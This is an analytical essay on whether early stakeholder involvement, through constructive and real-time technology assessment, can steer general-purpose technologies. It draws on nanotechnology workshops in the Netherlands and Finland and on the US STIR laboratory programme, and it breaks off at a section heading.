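# Can early stakeholder involvement steer a general-purpose technology?

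## The control dilemma and how to tell whether involvement steered anything

Technology assessment tries to predict how a technology will affect people and institutions, early enough for someone to act. In its oldest form, experts write reports for a legislature. From the 1980s, researchers in the Netherlands, and later in the United States, argued that these reports come too late, because engineers have settled most of the design by the time a parliament reads one. They wanted outsiders, who judge a technology as users, insurers, regulators or residents, to join the process much sooner, alongside the insiders who develop the technology and want it to succeed.

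People have since tried some form of early involvement with nanotechnology, workplace computers, wind turbines, genetically engineered mice and the rules for AI models. It is hard to tell whether it worked, because a workshop can change what its participants think without changing what engineers build, and a company can redesign one product without changing the direction of the technology as a whole. The second problem is especially serious for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), since a change to one model may have little effect on what other developers build next.

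### Too early to know, too late to change

The case for early involvement starts from a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when its consequences are unknown, but in his words, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Later writers call this the Collingridge dilemma.

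Collingridge's example was the car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, manufacturers and governments in 1908 could easily have changed how cars worked and how people used them, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the harms are well known, but changing the car means changing much else. Collingridge attributed this difficulty to entrenchment, the build-up of investment, habits, standards and dependent systems that makes a technology hard to change.

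The dilemma combines a lack of knowledge with a lack of power, but one can occur without the other. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, uses "knowledge" to mean an understanding of what the risks are, which activities cause them and how. It uses "control" to mean the technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support needed to address the risks. A novel engine may emit pollutants that chemists already understand well, so regulators need not wait decades to learn its effects. The paths to disaster in nuclear power and civil aviation are hard to calculate, but a fairly small number of competent operators run the systems, and engineers can build in layers of redundancy. Knowledge was weaker still in the early recombinant DNA experiments of the 1970s, but control was strong because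 the scientists were a small community that depended on public funding. Research stopped while experts assessed the danger.

So the dilemma describes a fairly common tendency that particular circumstances can soften. The article qualifies its own examples of success, noting that letting dirty cars onto the road and cleaning them up afterwards works only if the damage is reversible, and that the DNA episode may have been good judgement or plain luck.

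Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, point out that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as "early" or "late". They also say the dilemma assumes that the power to control a technology lies with somebody outside it, such as a politician, who acts on it as an engineer acts on a machine. If researchers and other participants can shape a technology from within, the choice between acting too soon and too late looks less stark. Advocates of early involvement took roughly this view.

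### Collingridge's remedy and a worked example

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable, and he thought forecasts could deepen entrenchment. Energy planners, for instance, assume generous growth in demand to be safe, and build large plants to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows as the planners said it would.

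Collingridge advised making decisions that can be corrected. By his definition, which Croy quotes, a decision is highly correctable when "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and correcting it costs little. In practice this means keeping several technical options open, preferring designs that still perform tolerably if an assumption proves wrong, and monitoring entrenchment as it builds. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

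An example with invented numbers shows why this differs from predicting better. Suppose removing a harmful feature of a technology would bring a benefit B of 50. Let p be the chance of picking the right change, and C the cost of making a change, whether or not it is the right one. The expected value of intervening is then p·B − C.

| When | p | C | p·B − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 1 | 9 |
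| Midway | 0.6 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 0.9 | 60 | −15 |
| Late, with correctable design | 0.9 | 5 | 40 |

In the first three rows, the best time to act is midway. Early action has a low cost but is mostly guesswork, and late action is worse than leaving the harm alone. Collingridge's remedy is to lower C, the cost of making a change. If the late cost is 5 instead of 60, waiting is clearly the best policy, and it remains the best for any late cost below 25. Another option is to raise p, the chance of choosing well. Early action becomes better than midway action once the early p passes 0.42, so if the knowledge outsiders bring is to justify involving them early, it has to roughly double that chance, which is a lot to expect from a few days of workshops.

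The example holds B fixed, which makes waiting look better than it is. If half the harm has happened by the late stage and nobody can undo it, B falls to 25 and the correctable late change is worth only 17.5, which is less than the value of acting midway.

Croy's more basic objection is that correctability costs money, and the cost is hardest to estimate when developers must decide whether to pay it. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring air pollution. Mistakes may also turn out to be rare or trivial, in which case the money is wasted. In the example, a correctable design gains 20 over the midway option, so it is worth paying up to 20 for it. But if there is only a one-in-four chance that the technology has a harmful feature, the expected gain drops to 5, and that probability is itself a prediction. Croy concludes that developers should include some correctable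 options among those they pursue, without insisting that all of them be correctable.

The objection seems to defeat any claim that correctability makes forecasting unnecessary, but it weakens the practical advice less. Estimating roughly how often technologies of a certain type go wrong, and how badly, requires much less foresight than predicting the harm from leaded petrol. Genus and Stirling read Collingridge as relying on this kind of rough knowledge, drawn from similar past decisions.

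The arithmetic adds up B and C as if the same person received the benefit and bore the cost. Usually a firm bears the cost of redesign, while the benefit goes to people who may never have heard of the firm. Outsiders might therefore matter even if they know nothing the engineers don't, because they have a reason to press for changes that insiders have a reason to avoid. Collingridge saw some of this, and by 1992 he was writing that trial-and-error learning needs interest groups "sharing power, each having a veto". But Genus and Stirling find that he never explained how to identify the affected parties in advance, or how to give them influence over decisions when other participants hold far more power.

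### Why a general-purpose technology is harder to steer

In the 1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term general-purpose technology its standard meaning of a technology that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. Electricity is one example. The trajectory of a general-purpose technology is the direction in which the whole technology develops over years, rather than the design of one product. The idea of a trajectory owes much to the economist Giovanni Dosi, who argued in 1982 that economic and institutional forces select which broad way of solving technical problems becomes established. The STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, a summary of that work, adds that Dosi could offer no model for predicting or engineering the result.

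Stakeholders can change a product without much changing the course of the technology behind it. *Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002) gives the example of artificial zeolites, crystals with pores of a chosen size and shape, which chemists were then exploring. One idea was to release them into polluted air as tiny floating scrubbers, but people would probably object to breathing them in. If they objected early and the laboratory dropped the idea, that would be a real and possibly important change. Yet the ability to make pores to order would still exist, other laboratories would put it to other uses, and nanotechnology as a whole would change very little. The more uses a technology has, and the more organisations work on it, the less any one design decision affects its overall course. A change reaches further when it affects something many products share, such as a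 common component, a technical standard or a rule that binds every developer.

Nanotechnology, the design and manipulation of materials at the atomic scale, is a close precedent for AI in this respect. Researchers have often classed it as general-purpose, though Youtie, Iacopetta and Graham (2008), in *Assessing the nature of nanotechnology*, noted that some had assumed this without documenting it. Graham and Iacopetta, in *Nanotechnology and the emergence of a general purpose technology*, then tested the classification on patents from 1975 to 2006 and found wide adoption and a spread of follow-on inventions. Patents record what inventors hoped would be useful, so they are better evidence of potential than of economic effect.

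Nanotechnology and AI are also both hard to define. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts them among the technologies whose single name covers a loose collection of methods and aims. Rules written for such a name tend to cover too much or too little, or developers avoid them by slightly changing their methods. The name also attracts extravagant promises and fears. In 2001, the US government was spending more than $400 million a year on nanotechnology and promising sweeping benefits, while the technologist Bill Joy warned of disaster from self-replicating machines. The parallel is imperfect because much nanotechnology was still laboratory research at that time, whereas AI companies sell general-purpose models to the public while still developing them.

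Even funders had trouble steering nanotechnology. Battard (2014), in *Policy Makers' Influence on the Emergence of a New Scientific Discipline*, studied six research teams in Ireland, where the state had funded nanotechnology since 2001. Policy makers partly reshaped the laboratories and their equipment. They had much less effect on how scientists thought about their problems, and that thinking still followed the established disciplines. Six teams in one small country cannot settle the matter, but workshop participants have much less leverage than funders and would probably find steering even harder.

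### Two proposals for getting in early

Dutch and US reformers both wanted to move beyond the approach best known from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from 1974 to 1995. Guston and Sarewitz saw two faults in assessment for parliaments. It usually needed a political trigger to start, and it was separate from the laboratories where the technology was developed. Experts could advise society on how to respond to an innovation but had little chance to alter it. Involving the public did not remove the second fault. Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, observes that participatory assessment also tends to examine options already designed, and that its main audience is the policy maker.

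Constructive technology assessment (CTA) is a Dutch approach that brings outside parties into the design process instead of assessing a finished technology. It grew out of a 1984 government memorandum and NOTA, the assessment organisation the government founded two years later. In a typical exercise, developers sit down with users, regulators and other interested groups, often with a facilitator, and each side says what it expects the technology to do and what would make it acceptable. Ideally they meet again as the design changes. Schot hoped for two kinds of learning. In first-order learning, designers find out what users and regulators already want and adjust the product. In second-order learning, the participants begin to question those wants, and perhaps whether the product is a sensible answer.

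CTA involves more than meetings, though. *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (Schot and Rip, 1997) describes three general strategies. The first is technology forcing, in which an authority sets a requirement that existing designs cannot meet. The second is strategic niche management, which gives a new technology a protected space for trial use. The third is to create permanent places where developers and others can align their plans.

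Schot insists that designers and outsiders must interact. In 1995, residents of Groningen held four intensive workshops on the city's traffic and came up with several feasible new systems, but the traffic engineers did not attend. Schot thought their absence defeated the whole purpose of the workshops, however good the ideas were.

Real-time technology assessment (RTTA) is a US approach that runs social research and public engagement alongside laboratory research from the start. Guston and Sarewitz proposed it with nanotechnology as their example, and gave it four linked parts:

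- historical case studies of comparable technologies, such as the public's different reactions to genetic modification in medicine and in farming;
- maps of who is researching what, which researchers update as the field moves;
- media analysis and surveys that follow public knowledge and attitudes over time, so that trouble shows up before a product exists;
- assessment proper, in which laboratory scientists and lay people work through scenarios of what the research might lead to.

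Guston and Sarewitz say they took RTTA's mapping and its dialogue between producers and consumers from CTA, and added the history and the repeated surveys. They left out CTA's early experiments with new technologies because RTTA works inside the research that produces those technologies.

In the worked example's terms, both approaches try to raise p while C is still low. They also borrow from Collingridge. Schot wants developers to structure their work so that they can defer or reverse choices, and Guston and Sarewitz favour small steps with constant monitoring over prediction. Neither gives the outsiders authority. Developers can listen carefully to a workshop and still do as they like, so the approaches address the dilemma's knowledge problem much more fully than its power problem.

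CTA's home institution, NOTA, soon moved away from it. After an evaluation in 1992, NOTA became the Rathenau Institute, took Parliament as its main client and turned to public debates and consensus conferences. Later practitioners applied the two approaches to nanotechnology through Dutch workshops on lab-on-a-chip devices and through social scientists who joined US laboratories.

### Levels of outcome

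CTA's own yardstick cannot show whether a technology changed course. Schot judges an exercise by whether participants anticipated effects, saw technical and social choices as connected, and learned from one another. These are qualities of a process, and Schot says openly that CTA treats a broader design process as an end in itself and accepts uncertainty about what comes out of it. A test of steering needs a scale of results:

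1. Learning: participants know or think something new.
2. A changed research or funding decision.
3. A changed design, or a changed rule that governs design.
4. A changed trajectory.

The levels run from easy to hard, but a case doesn't have to pass through them in order. For example, a regulator can change a rule without anybody having learned much.

Schot's own Dutch cases illustrate the scale. In a project on meat substitutes, representatives of firms, universities, supermarkets, ministries, consumers and environmental groups met three times. They learned about each other's constraints, and developers found that they had neglected taste and texture. Several firms and universities then began new research programmes, which is level 2. Nobody questioned the values people attach to food, and the follow-up research dropped the CTA practices. NOTA's PRISMA project, which encouraged cleaner technology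 in firms, reached level 3 in a modest way: some firms began to consider environmental effects when designing products, and ministries moved their support from filtering pollution to preventing it. But the project ended up producing many small, easy fixes and none of the more radical designs that would have required talks with environmental groups and users.

The third case was a planned extension of Rotterdam's harbour. In 1996 the Dutch government opened a year of public debate on whether the country needed it. It decided to build, and added some measures and further studies of the environmental consequences. In a survey of participants, 71% said citizens had had little influence. This case reaches level 2 at most, and none of the three comes near level 4.

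### Three questions for every case

A level describes what changed, but showing that involvement caused the change takes more evidence. The first question is whether the affected community was present, meaning people who will live with a technology's effects but do not develop, fund or sell it. Often they were not. Genus and Stirling complain that CTA and its successors have dealt mostly with scientists, funders, policy makers and firms, and have left citizens in second or third place. Timing is part of the problem. Guston and Sarewitz admit that stakeholders are hard to find when nobody yet knows what is at stake, and that people may see little reason to attend. They suggest starting with projects that resemble existing controversies, where concerned groups may already exist, and paying participants if necessary. Early involvement therefore has its own dilemma, because the people with most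 reason to take part may not realise they have a stake until the design is harder to change.

The next question is whether stakeholders had a decision point to influence, meaning a moment when someone with authority chooses whether or how a project goes on. The Groningen residents had good ideas, but no engineer was in the room to take them up. In Rotterdam there was a decision, but many senior officials and business leaders stayed out of the open discussion and commented only after it ended.

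The hardest thing to determine is what would have happened without stakeholder involvement. Schot writes that the extra harbour studies would never have come about without the open planning process. That may well be right, but Schot offers no comparison case, and the government, already in trouble over an unpopular freight railway, had other reasons to make concessions.

Guston and Sarewitz proposed a test. Before the public gets involved, researchers write down a scenario of where a laboratory's work is heading. Scientists and lay people then develop alternatives together, and the researchers watch which version comes true. If an alternative does, they count that as influence. But the original scenario is a forecast, and Collingridge argued that forecasts are least reliable at this early stage. A laboratory can also depart from the scenario for reasons unrelated to the meetings, such as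 a failed experiment or a competitor publishing first. A similar laboratory that had no such meetings would make a better baseline. So would a design document from before the first meeting, compared with the one that followed. Interviews with participants are much easier to get, but they may overstate the influence because people who gave up their time for a workshop would like to think it mattered.

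## Workshops on lab-on-a-chip technology in the Netherlands

The records of one Dutch attempt to apply CTA to nanotechnology are detailed enough to follow the participants from a first interview back to their ordinary work. Van Merkerk (2007), in *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies*, describes the interviews and workshops he ran on lab-on-a-chip technology between May 2005 and February 2006. Lab-on-a-chip devices move very small amounts of liquid through channels in a chip. A doctor could use one to test a drop of blood during an appointment instead of sending a sample to a laboratory. Two months after the workshops, he telephoned all fifty participants and asked what had changed in their work. Most had learned something, but very few had acted on it.

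### An assessment programme inside NanoNed

The project was part of NanoNed, a consortium of eight Dutch research institutes that worked on nanotechnology with government funding and industrial partners such as Philips. In 2002 its acting director, David Reinhoudt, had noticed that nanotechnology's social implications were getting attention in the United States and wanted to act early. He asked Arie Rip, one of the founders of CTA, to spend a million euros on technology assessment, and said a proposal of a few pages would be enough. The assessment programme began in 2003.

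This arrangement dealt with one of the faults that Guston and Sarewitz had found in older technology assessment, its distance from the laboratories. The assessment programme also added to NanoNed's credibility, whether or not it altered any research, because government agencies and reviewers thought it important. It was fairly small, at about 1% of the budget according to Van Merkerk. By comparison, in 2001 the Dutch government earmarked 4% of its €189 million in genomics research funding for work on ethical, legal, social and economic aspects, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*.

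Lab-on-a-chip research was more than fifteen years old by then, but it was still early by the standard of the Collingridge dilemma, since Van Merkerk found that entrenchment was only beginning. Biologists who experimented on living cells, for instance, had got used to polymer chips, and each new experiment strengthened the habit. But he found no technical option that the field had discarded, and few products had reached the market. Scientists were also looking for ways to get their devices out of the laboratory and into use. If early involvement can steer a technology, these were good conditions for it.

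### From individual scenarios to group discussion

Van Merkerk first wrote two three-page papers for the participants, one on the history of the field and one on its science, so that an insurer could follow a conversation with a chip designer. He then interviewed people one at a time, for an hour or two each. Each interviewee described how medical uses of the technology might develop, what would drive them and what could hinder them, and connected the technical points to economic, political and cultural ones. The interviews produced 54 scenarios, and participants could read anonymous versions on a website before they met.

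The third step was a one-afternoon workshop, held four times with twelve or thirteen people in each. He varied who took part and how the discussion was set up. Two workshops had only insiders, nearly all of them scientists and company staff. The other two brought a few scientists and company representatives together with health professionals, policy makers, an insurer and a venture capitalist. In one workshop of each kind, two participants presented their scenarios for the group to discuss. In the other, the group voted on what to discuss, starting from a list of the points on which the 54 scenarios differed most.

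At the mixed workshop of 1 February 2006, thirteen people sat at computers, typed in suggestions and voted on them. Each had three votes for the opening discussion. The question of what the "real" market would be in 2010 got eight votes, the desirability of self-testing got five, and the privacy and availability of genetic information got none. In the next round they discussed useful applications that no company was developing, and someone proposed small coalitions to develop, use and pay for experiments. The participants then came up with more than fifty possible applications in a ten-minute brainstorm and scored their favourites for feasibility and desirability. Towards the end somebody asked why the good devices that already existed were hardly used, and nobody had a full answer.

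The mixed groups spent little time on the technology itself. When outsiders asked whether a device could do what they wanted, the scientists assured them that it could, and the group moved on to costs, reimbursement and who should take the lead. Van Merkerk suspects that the scientists would have qualified these assurances in the laboratory. The insider groups did argue about modules, integration and production costs, but no doctors or insurers were present. So the people whom CTA is supposed to bring into the design process mostly discussed what would happen to a device after it was designed.

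### Much learning and little action

At the end of the afternoon, 98% of participants wanted some kind of follow-up, and more than 70% expected the workshop to affect their work. Van Merkerk waited two months before the interviews so that this enthusiasm could wear off. The table gives the results, ordered roughly from changes in thinking to changes in behaviour.

| Two months after the workshops | Share of participants |
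|---|---|
| Revised their scenario, at least in detail | 85% |
| Considered more actors or aspects in their work | 75% |
| Told colleagues different things about the technology | just over 70% |
| Looked differently at collaboration | about 50% |
| Monitored their surroundings more widely | about 30% |
| Changed their strategy in some way | about 19% |
| Started something new | a few people |
| Started something new between insiders and outsiders | nobody |

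The 30% and 19% follow from his figures. Of the 75% who now considered more actors or aspects, about 40% monitored more widely and about a quarter had changed strategy. Nobody outside that group reported either change, so about 19% of all participants, or roughly nine people, had changed strategy. Even this may overstate the change, because his only example of a changed strategy is a plan to involve more parties, such as the government.

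The figures for learning also need some care. Van Merkerk reports six indicators based on fewer questions, so the same 85% counts as both increased knowledge and factual learning, and the same 75% as both changed opinions and reflection. He acknowledges the overlap. Participants also had to reread their scenarios before the call, and the 85% includes anyone who then wanted to change a detail.

The study had no comparison group of similar scientists and insurers who had not attended the workshops, and people who work in a fast-moving field revise their expectations anyway. The evaluator had also designed the workshops, and one of his supervisors was Rip, who led NanoNed's assessment programme. To guard against polite answers, the evaluator repeatedly asked participants whether a change came from the workshops and requested examples. Any remaining bias would tend to exaggerate the workshops'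 effect, so the lack of action is the study's most believable result.

The workshops reached level 1 on the scale of outcome levels. A few participants arranged to meet each other or took an idea further inside their own organisation, but there is no record of a research or funding decision that changed as a result.

### Why so little followed

Van Merkerk gives several reasons for the gap. The main one, which he calls the intramural effect, is that a workshop frees people from the constraints of their normal work only until they return to it. One scientist planned on the train home to change direction and write new proposals, but did neither once back in the laboratory. Another said that projects were already running and that changes would have to wait for new ones. Van Merkerk also cites older research which found that people readily take general ideas from other professions but rely on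 their own profession for practical problem-solving. If so, a chip designer may understand health insurance better after a workshop and still design chips in the same way.

These explanations are plausible, but interviews after two months can't show whether people have postponed action or will never take it. Van Merkerk recommends another round of interviews after six to twelve months. The nearest he came to one was a telephone call in spring 2007 to Albert van den Berg, a professor of lab-on-a-chip technology who had taken part. By then, a company that grew out of van den Berg's research group was working with a health insurer. This looks like the kind of link between insiders and outsiders that had been missing, though van Merkerk says that it was not a direct result of the workshops and adds in a note that his own later efforts had helped to bring it about. He credits the workshops only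 with making the parties more aware of each other.

The lack of a decision point probably mattered too. If a research group can change course only when it plans its next project, it needs to hear from outsiders then, but nothing in the design connected the workshops to that planning. He comes close to this view in his conclusions, where he argues for a series of activities tied to decision-making instead of a single exercise.

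*Tailoring CTA for emerging technologies* (Van Merkerk and Smits, 2008) presents the method as a way to "bypass" the Collingridge dilemma. The thesis concludes more cautiously that the dilemma remains but people become better at handling it. The interviews support the cautious claim at most, since better handling of the dilemma should eventually be visible in somebody's decisions.

### Which workshops worked best

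Participants learned most in the mixed workshops. About 60% of them came to see collaboration differently, compared with 40% of the insiders who had chosen their issues and 25% of the insiders who had listened to presented scenarios. The insiders' scenario workshop did worst on nearly every measure. Only about 40% of its participants now considered more actors or aspects, which implies around 85% for the other three workshops together.

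Van Merkerk went through the transcripts line by line to find out why. In the weakest workshop, a scenario presented to the group set off a dispute that took up a third of the afternoon. One side expected complex chips to revolutionise health care, and the other thought existing technology could already do the job. Both sides repeated themselves, which left no time for other topics. Mixed groups had another advantage, which was that they could question the person concerned. In one mixed workshop, somebody asked the insurer and got an answer. A group made up only of insiders speculated at length about what health insurers would do, until a scientist pointed out that they had drifted off the subject.

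He recommends a mixed group that chooses its own issues. The evidence for mixing is fairly good, since both mixed workshops did well and the transcripts suggest how mixing helped. There is less support for letting the group choose its issues, because the two mixed workshops did equally well overall. That preference therefore depends on the insider groups, where 40% of a dozen people is about five. Each combination had only one workshop, so a different pair of personalities might have reversed the result. None of the four designs was noticeably better at producing action.

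### Who spoke for patients

No patients attended, although they would have to live with these devices. Other participants, including insiders, told the group what patients would and wouldn't want. The closest to a patient representative was someone from what van Merkerk calls a patient-oriented institution. He notes that such institutions represent themselves as well as patients.

That person made one of the few remarks in the published extracts that questioned the whole effort. The representative said health care would gain more from applying the cost-effective guidelines it already had than from what it was spending on innovation. A small company's representative was incredulous, and the group then discussed the definition of innovation. Schot's second-order learning, in which participants question what they want from a technology, would have had to start from a remark like this.

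There were practical reasons to limit the guest list. Larger or more varied groups find it harder to hold a conversation, and one participant from outside both medicine and technology said it had been difficult to join in. But the choice affected what people learned. In the follow-up interviews, nine participants brought up health insurers and had come to better understand their role in deciding which innovations succeed. Insurers can refuse to pay for a device, so developers have a commercial reason to listen to them. Patients have much less leverage, and the workshops did not compensate for that.

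### A Finnish workshop with consumers in the room

A Finnish exercise suggests that the absence of some participants does not fully explain the lack of action. *Taming the Golem* (Heiskanen, 2005) reports on a workshop about online grocery shopping, held over two evenings in May 2002. The organisers sent out 200 invitations, and 31 people came, including managers from the two largest retail chains, technology companies, researchers, environmental and consumer groups, and several ordinary consumers.

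The aim was to find forms of online shopping that would be better for the environment and society. The groups came up with some sensible ideas, such as having a corner shop keep a small stock and let customers order everything else online, having competing chains share a warehouse, and using a single van to deliver groceries, post and medicines. About six months later, the organisers interviewed seven participants, mainly from firms that could have used the ideas, and found that nobody had implemented any of them. One business representative estimated that 95% of the suggestions were old ones that had proved infeasible, 2% were ones the company had considered and abandoned, and 3% were new.

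The workshop most clearly influenced a manager who had signed up but could not attend. He worked at Tradeka, a cooperative chain with many small shops, and received the summary report. Tradeka then decided to publish a plan for combining corner shops with internet sales, which it had held back for some time. This was a real decision, and arguably a weak case of level 2, but the workshop affected the plan's timing, not its content. Mergers and foreign competition soon pushed the plan aside.

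Heiskanen thinks bad timing was partly to blame. The internet boom had just collapsed, and retailers had closed their online shops or put them on hold. Online grocery shopping was still new enough to change, but the firms had no money to change it. So a technology can be at an early stage while its developers are unable to act on advice, a possibility the Collingridge dilemma leaves out.

The Finnish evidence has the same weaknesses as the Dutch. The organisers evaluated their own workshop, interviewed fewer than a quarter of the participants, and had no comparison group. But as in Utrecht, the organisers found hardly any practical effect, even though they had the most reason to report success.

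Heiskanen also noticed a drawback in asking people to be constructive. Inviting them to improve a technology can discourage them from saying that they would rather not have it. Participants had brought 29 critical or sceptical topics to discuss, more than any other kind. Yet many groups spent much of their time on how to rescue online shopping, and some people felt afterwards that there had been too little room for fundamental criticism.

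### Talk, power and the reply from CTA's defenders

Critics of CTA have raised two objections that apply to both exercises. The first is that a method based on discussion favours people who are good at discussing. Scientists and managers argue their case as part of their jobs, and ordinary citizens may attend a workshop without influencing it much.

The evidence on this is mixed. The computer system in Utrecht gave every participant the same chance to type in ideas and the same number of votes, which helps those who are reluctant to interrupt. In Finland, Heiskanen counted who spoke in half of the group sessions. Company representatives and experts talked somewhat more, but consumers and campaign groups also spoke quite often. However, participants who speak may still get little response. *Creating Inquiry Between Technology Developers and Civil Society Actors* describes an event at the European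 Parliament where campaign groups and trade unions presented position papers on nanotechnology, including on safety at work. The scientists and industry representatives attending shared some of these concerns but responded very little. In general, they took up a point only after a moderator had declared it a matter of common concern.

A good moderator can do less about the other objection, that CTA doesn't change who holds power. Heiskanen observes that some firms would rather not discover the social problems their technology may cause, or reveal their plans to people who might object. Participants can set rank and commercial interest aside for an afternoon workshop, but afterwards the retail chain still decides what to sell and the laboratory what to build.

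Defenders of CTA reply that the workshops are a soft intervention in developments that will go on regardless, meant to get decision-makers to take more into account, and that CTA was never mainly a way to redistribute power. On this view, a carefully prepared scenario helps weaker participants because it gives everyone something specific to argue about. Van Merkerk adds that governments could use the method to give a say to people who usually have none, and that CTA's founders intended participants to give far more than a single day. Heiskanen likewise finds that longer projects have done more to shape technologies, citing the Dutch work on meat substitutes and Finnish projects that adapted particular technologies to their users.

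A process that runs for years would probably help with the obstacles the Dutch scientists described, because it is more likely to coincide with the start of a new project. It would help much less with a developer who understands an objection but has a commercial reason to ignore it.

Later nanotechnology programmes did not settle whether early stakeholder involvement can steer a technology. According to a summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, an engagement project called NanoDiode improved understanding between stakeholders, but it is still unclear exactly how to make research respond to society's needs. In the Netherlands, NanoNed's successor, NanoNextNL, required its researchers, rather than just inviting them, to consider the risks and social effects of their work, but its technical PhD students struggled to find the time.

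## Social scientists in laboratories and a citizens' forum in the United States

The Dutch workshops changed what scientists thought much more than what they did in the laboratory. A US programme tried to change practice too by placing an outsider in each laboratory for about three months to discuss decisions with scientists as they made them. Its investigators recorded practical changes in two-thirds of the laboratories, a far higher rate than in the Dutch workshops. But most of the changes were small, and the outsider was usually a doctoral student with no special stake in the technology.

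The programme was part of the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, which was the main trial of RTTA. David Guston, who had proposed RTTA with Daniel Sarewitz, directed the centre, and the US National Science Foundation funded it from 2005. In 2003, Congress had passed a law calling for social considerations to become part of nanotechnology research, without saying how. The centre's staff mapped nanotechnology research, surveyed public opinion and wrote scenarios. Two of its activities are the easiest to check for results. Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) placed social scientists in laboratories, and the National Citizens' Technology Forum asked members of the public what they thought of using new technology to enhance human abilities.

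### Working in the midstream

Erik Fisher, who directed STIR, had developed its method as a doctoral student at the University of Colorado, where he spent 33 months studying an engineering laboratory. He called the method midstream modulation. Funders choose which research to support upstream, and regulators deal with the products downstream. The midstream is the research in between, where scientists make many small choices about materials, methods and what to try next. Modulation means adjusting those choices gradually, without trying to redirect the whole project.

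*From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)* (Stavrianakis, 2015) describes STIR as a reply to the ethics research attached to the Human Genome Project, which STIR's designers thought had stayed too far outside the laboratory to affect the science. Stavrianakis, a STIR investigator who later became a critic, heard Fisher tell recruits at a training workshop in January 2009 that outside attempts to control science were not necessarily misguided but had been ineffective. Scientists had much autonomy, so Fisher wanted to find out what could change if they governed themselves differently.

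The theory describes three stages. At first, social factors influence a scientist's decisions without the scientist noticing. Next, the scientist becomes aware of these factors. Some scientists then deliberately act on that awareness, and only this third stage changes anything beyond their own thinking.

### One decision in four boxes

Schuurbiers (2011), in *What happens in the Lab*, reports on two of the STIR studies, one in Delft and one at Arizona State University. In each place he followed two doctoral students in molecular biology for 12 weeks. He interviewed them at the beginning and the end, spent eight to twelve hours a week in their laboratories, and regularly went through their decisions with them using Fisher's decision protocol, a sheet of paper divided into four boxes. One of the Delft students had to choose a gene to insert into a micro-organism. His case fills the boxes like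 this:

| Box | What goes in it | The gene decision |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | A situation that calls for a decision | The student wants to add a gene from another species |
| Alternatives | The available courses of action | A human gene or a mouse gene, both technically suitable |
| Considerations | Anything that bears on the choice | With his supervisors: how well each gene would work, whether the DNA was available in a usable form, scientific novelty. With Schuurbiers: public image, and unease about using human DNA |
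| Outcome | The option chosen | The mouse gene |

The student had never raised his unease with his supervisors. When Schuurbiers asked why the source mattered, since a gene is a sequence that chemists can synthesise, the student answered, "You put a piece of human in a micro-organism." He added that he would mind less if someone made the DNA from scratch, using the human sequence as a template. The two then discussed public worries about genetic modification and different approaches to ethics. The student later said he had never thought the matter through before.

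However, he had already chosen the mouse gene before this conversation. The protocol brought out a moral reason that the technical discussions had left out, but the decision stayed the same. This is level 1, learning, on the outcome scale.

The example Fisher used to train his recruits went further. As Stavrianakis recounts it, a doctoral student in the Colorado laboratory had remarked that an experimental material, the only one the laboratory's director had specified, was "messy". Over several weeks Fisher and the student discussed its problems and possible alternatives, and the student switched to a material that suited the experiment better and was better for the environment. The switch opened a new line of research for the whole laboratory. This reaches level 2, a changed research decision, but the example was the programme's showpiece, so it is a poor guide to what usually happened.

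### What changed in thirty laboratories

The original plan was for ten doctoral students to study two laboratories each. Others joined, and the project eventually covered 30 laboratories in 13 countries, working on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other new fields. In his final report to the National Science Foundation, Fisher wrote that scientists came to think about their work in new ways in 93% of the studies. The investigators recorded more deliberation about values in 83% of the studies and practical changes to laboratory procedures or research directions in 66%.

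The investigators could choose whether to use the decision protocol. Practice changed in all 11 studies that used it often, in about nine of the 11 that used it rarely, and in none of the eight that did not use it to structure the conversations. The difference in deliberation was smaller, with some recorded in 95% of the studies that used the protocol and in half of those that didn't.

The changes were modest. Fisher and Guston (2012) describe several in *STIR*, a progress report on the project. In one laboratory, Schuurbiers gave a talk pointing out that people were breaking safety rules, for instance by opening cupboards while wearing contaminated gloves. A heated argument followed, and a few days later some members had started wearing their lab coats again. In an environmental engineering laboratory, a researcher told the investigator that discussing how the group disposed of nanomaterials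 was "a waste of time". Soon afterwards he stopped putting them in the municipal rubbish and called a meeting about whether they counted as hazardous waste, but the group could not settle the question. A British researcher was testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. After a session with the protocol, he switched from studying the wet part of the cycle, where he had found nothing, to the dry part, where he found a good deal.

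The detergent experiment counts as level 2 because the scientists changed a research decision. The lab coats are harder to classify because the safety rules already existed and the scientists had stopped following them. The waste case is more important than its size suggests because it is the only one of the three in which people outside the laboratory clearly stood to benefit, and because it exposed a gap in the rules that nobody present had the authority to fill.

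Some changes simply made the research faster. In one laboratory, scientists cut nearly 15 hours from a treatment process. Fisher treats such gains as evidence that social responsiveness and good science support each other. That may be true, but saving 15 hours doesn't show that the research became more responsive to society, and the 66% figure doesn't separate gains in speed from gains in responsiveness.

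Fisher and Guston also report that a year and a half after Schuurbiers left his second laboratory, its director said that some changes had lasted and others had not. The director thought they lasted only where they were connected to what motivated the graduate student's own research. This agrees with Schuurbiers's finding that the students became willing to discuss wider questions once they saw that the conversations also helped with their experiments. It is also what one would expect if the people who have to work with a change decide whether to keep it. They will probably keep a change that saves them time, but nobody in the laboratory would defend one that takes up a student's time to protect strangers.

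### How much the protocol explains

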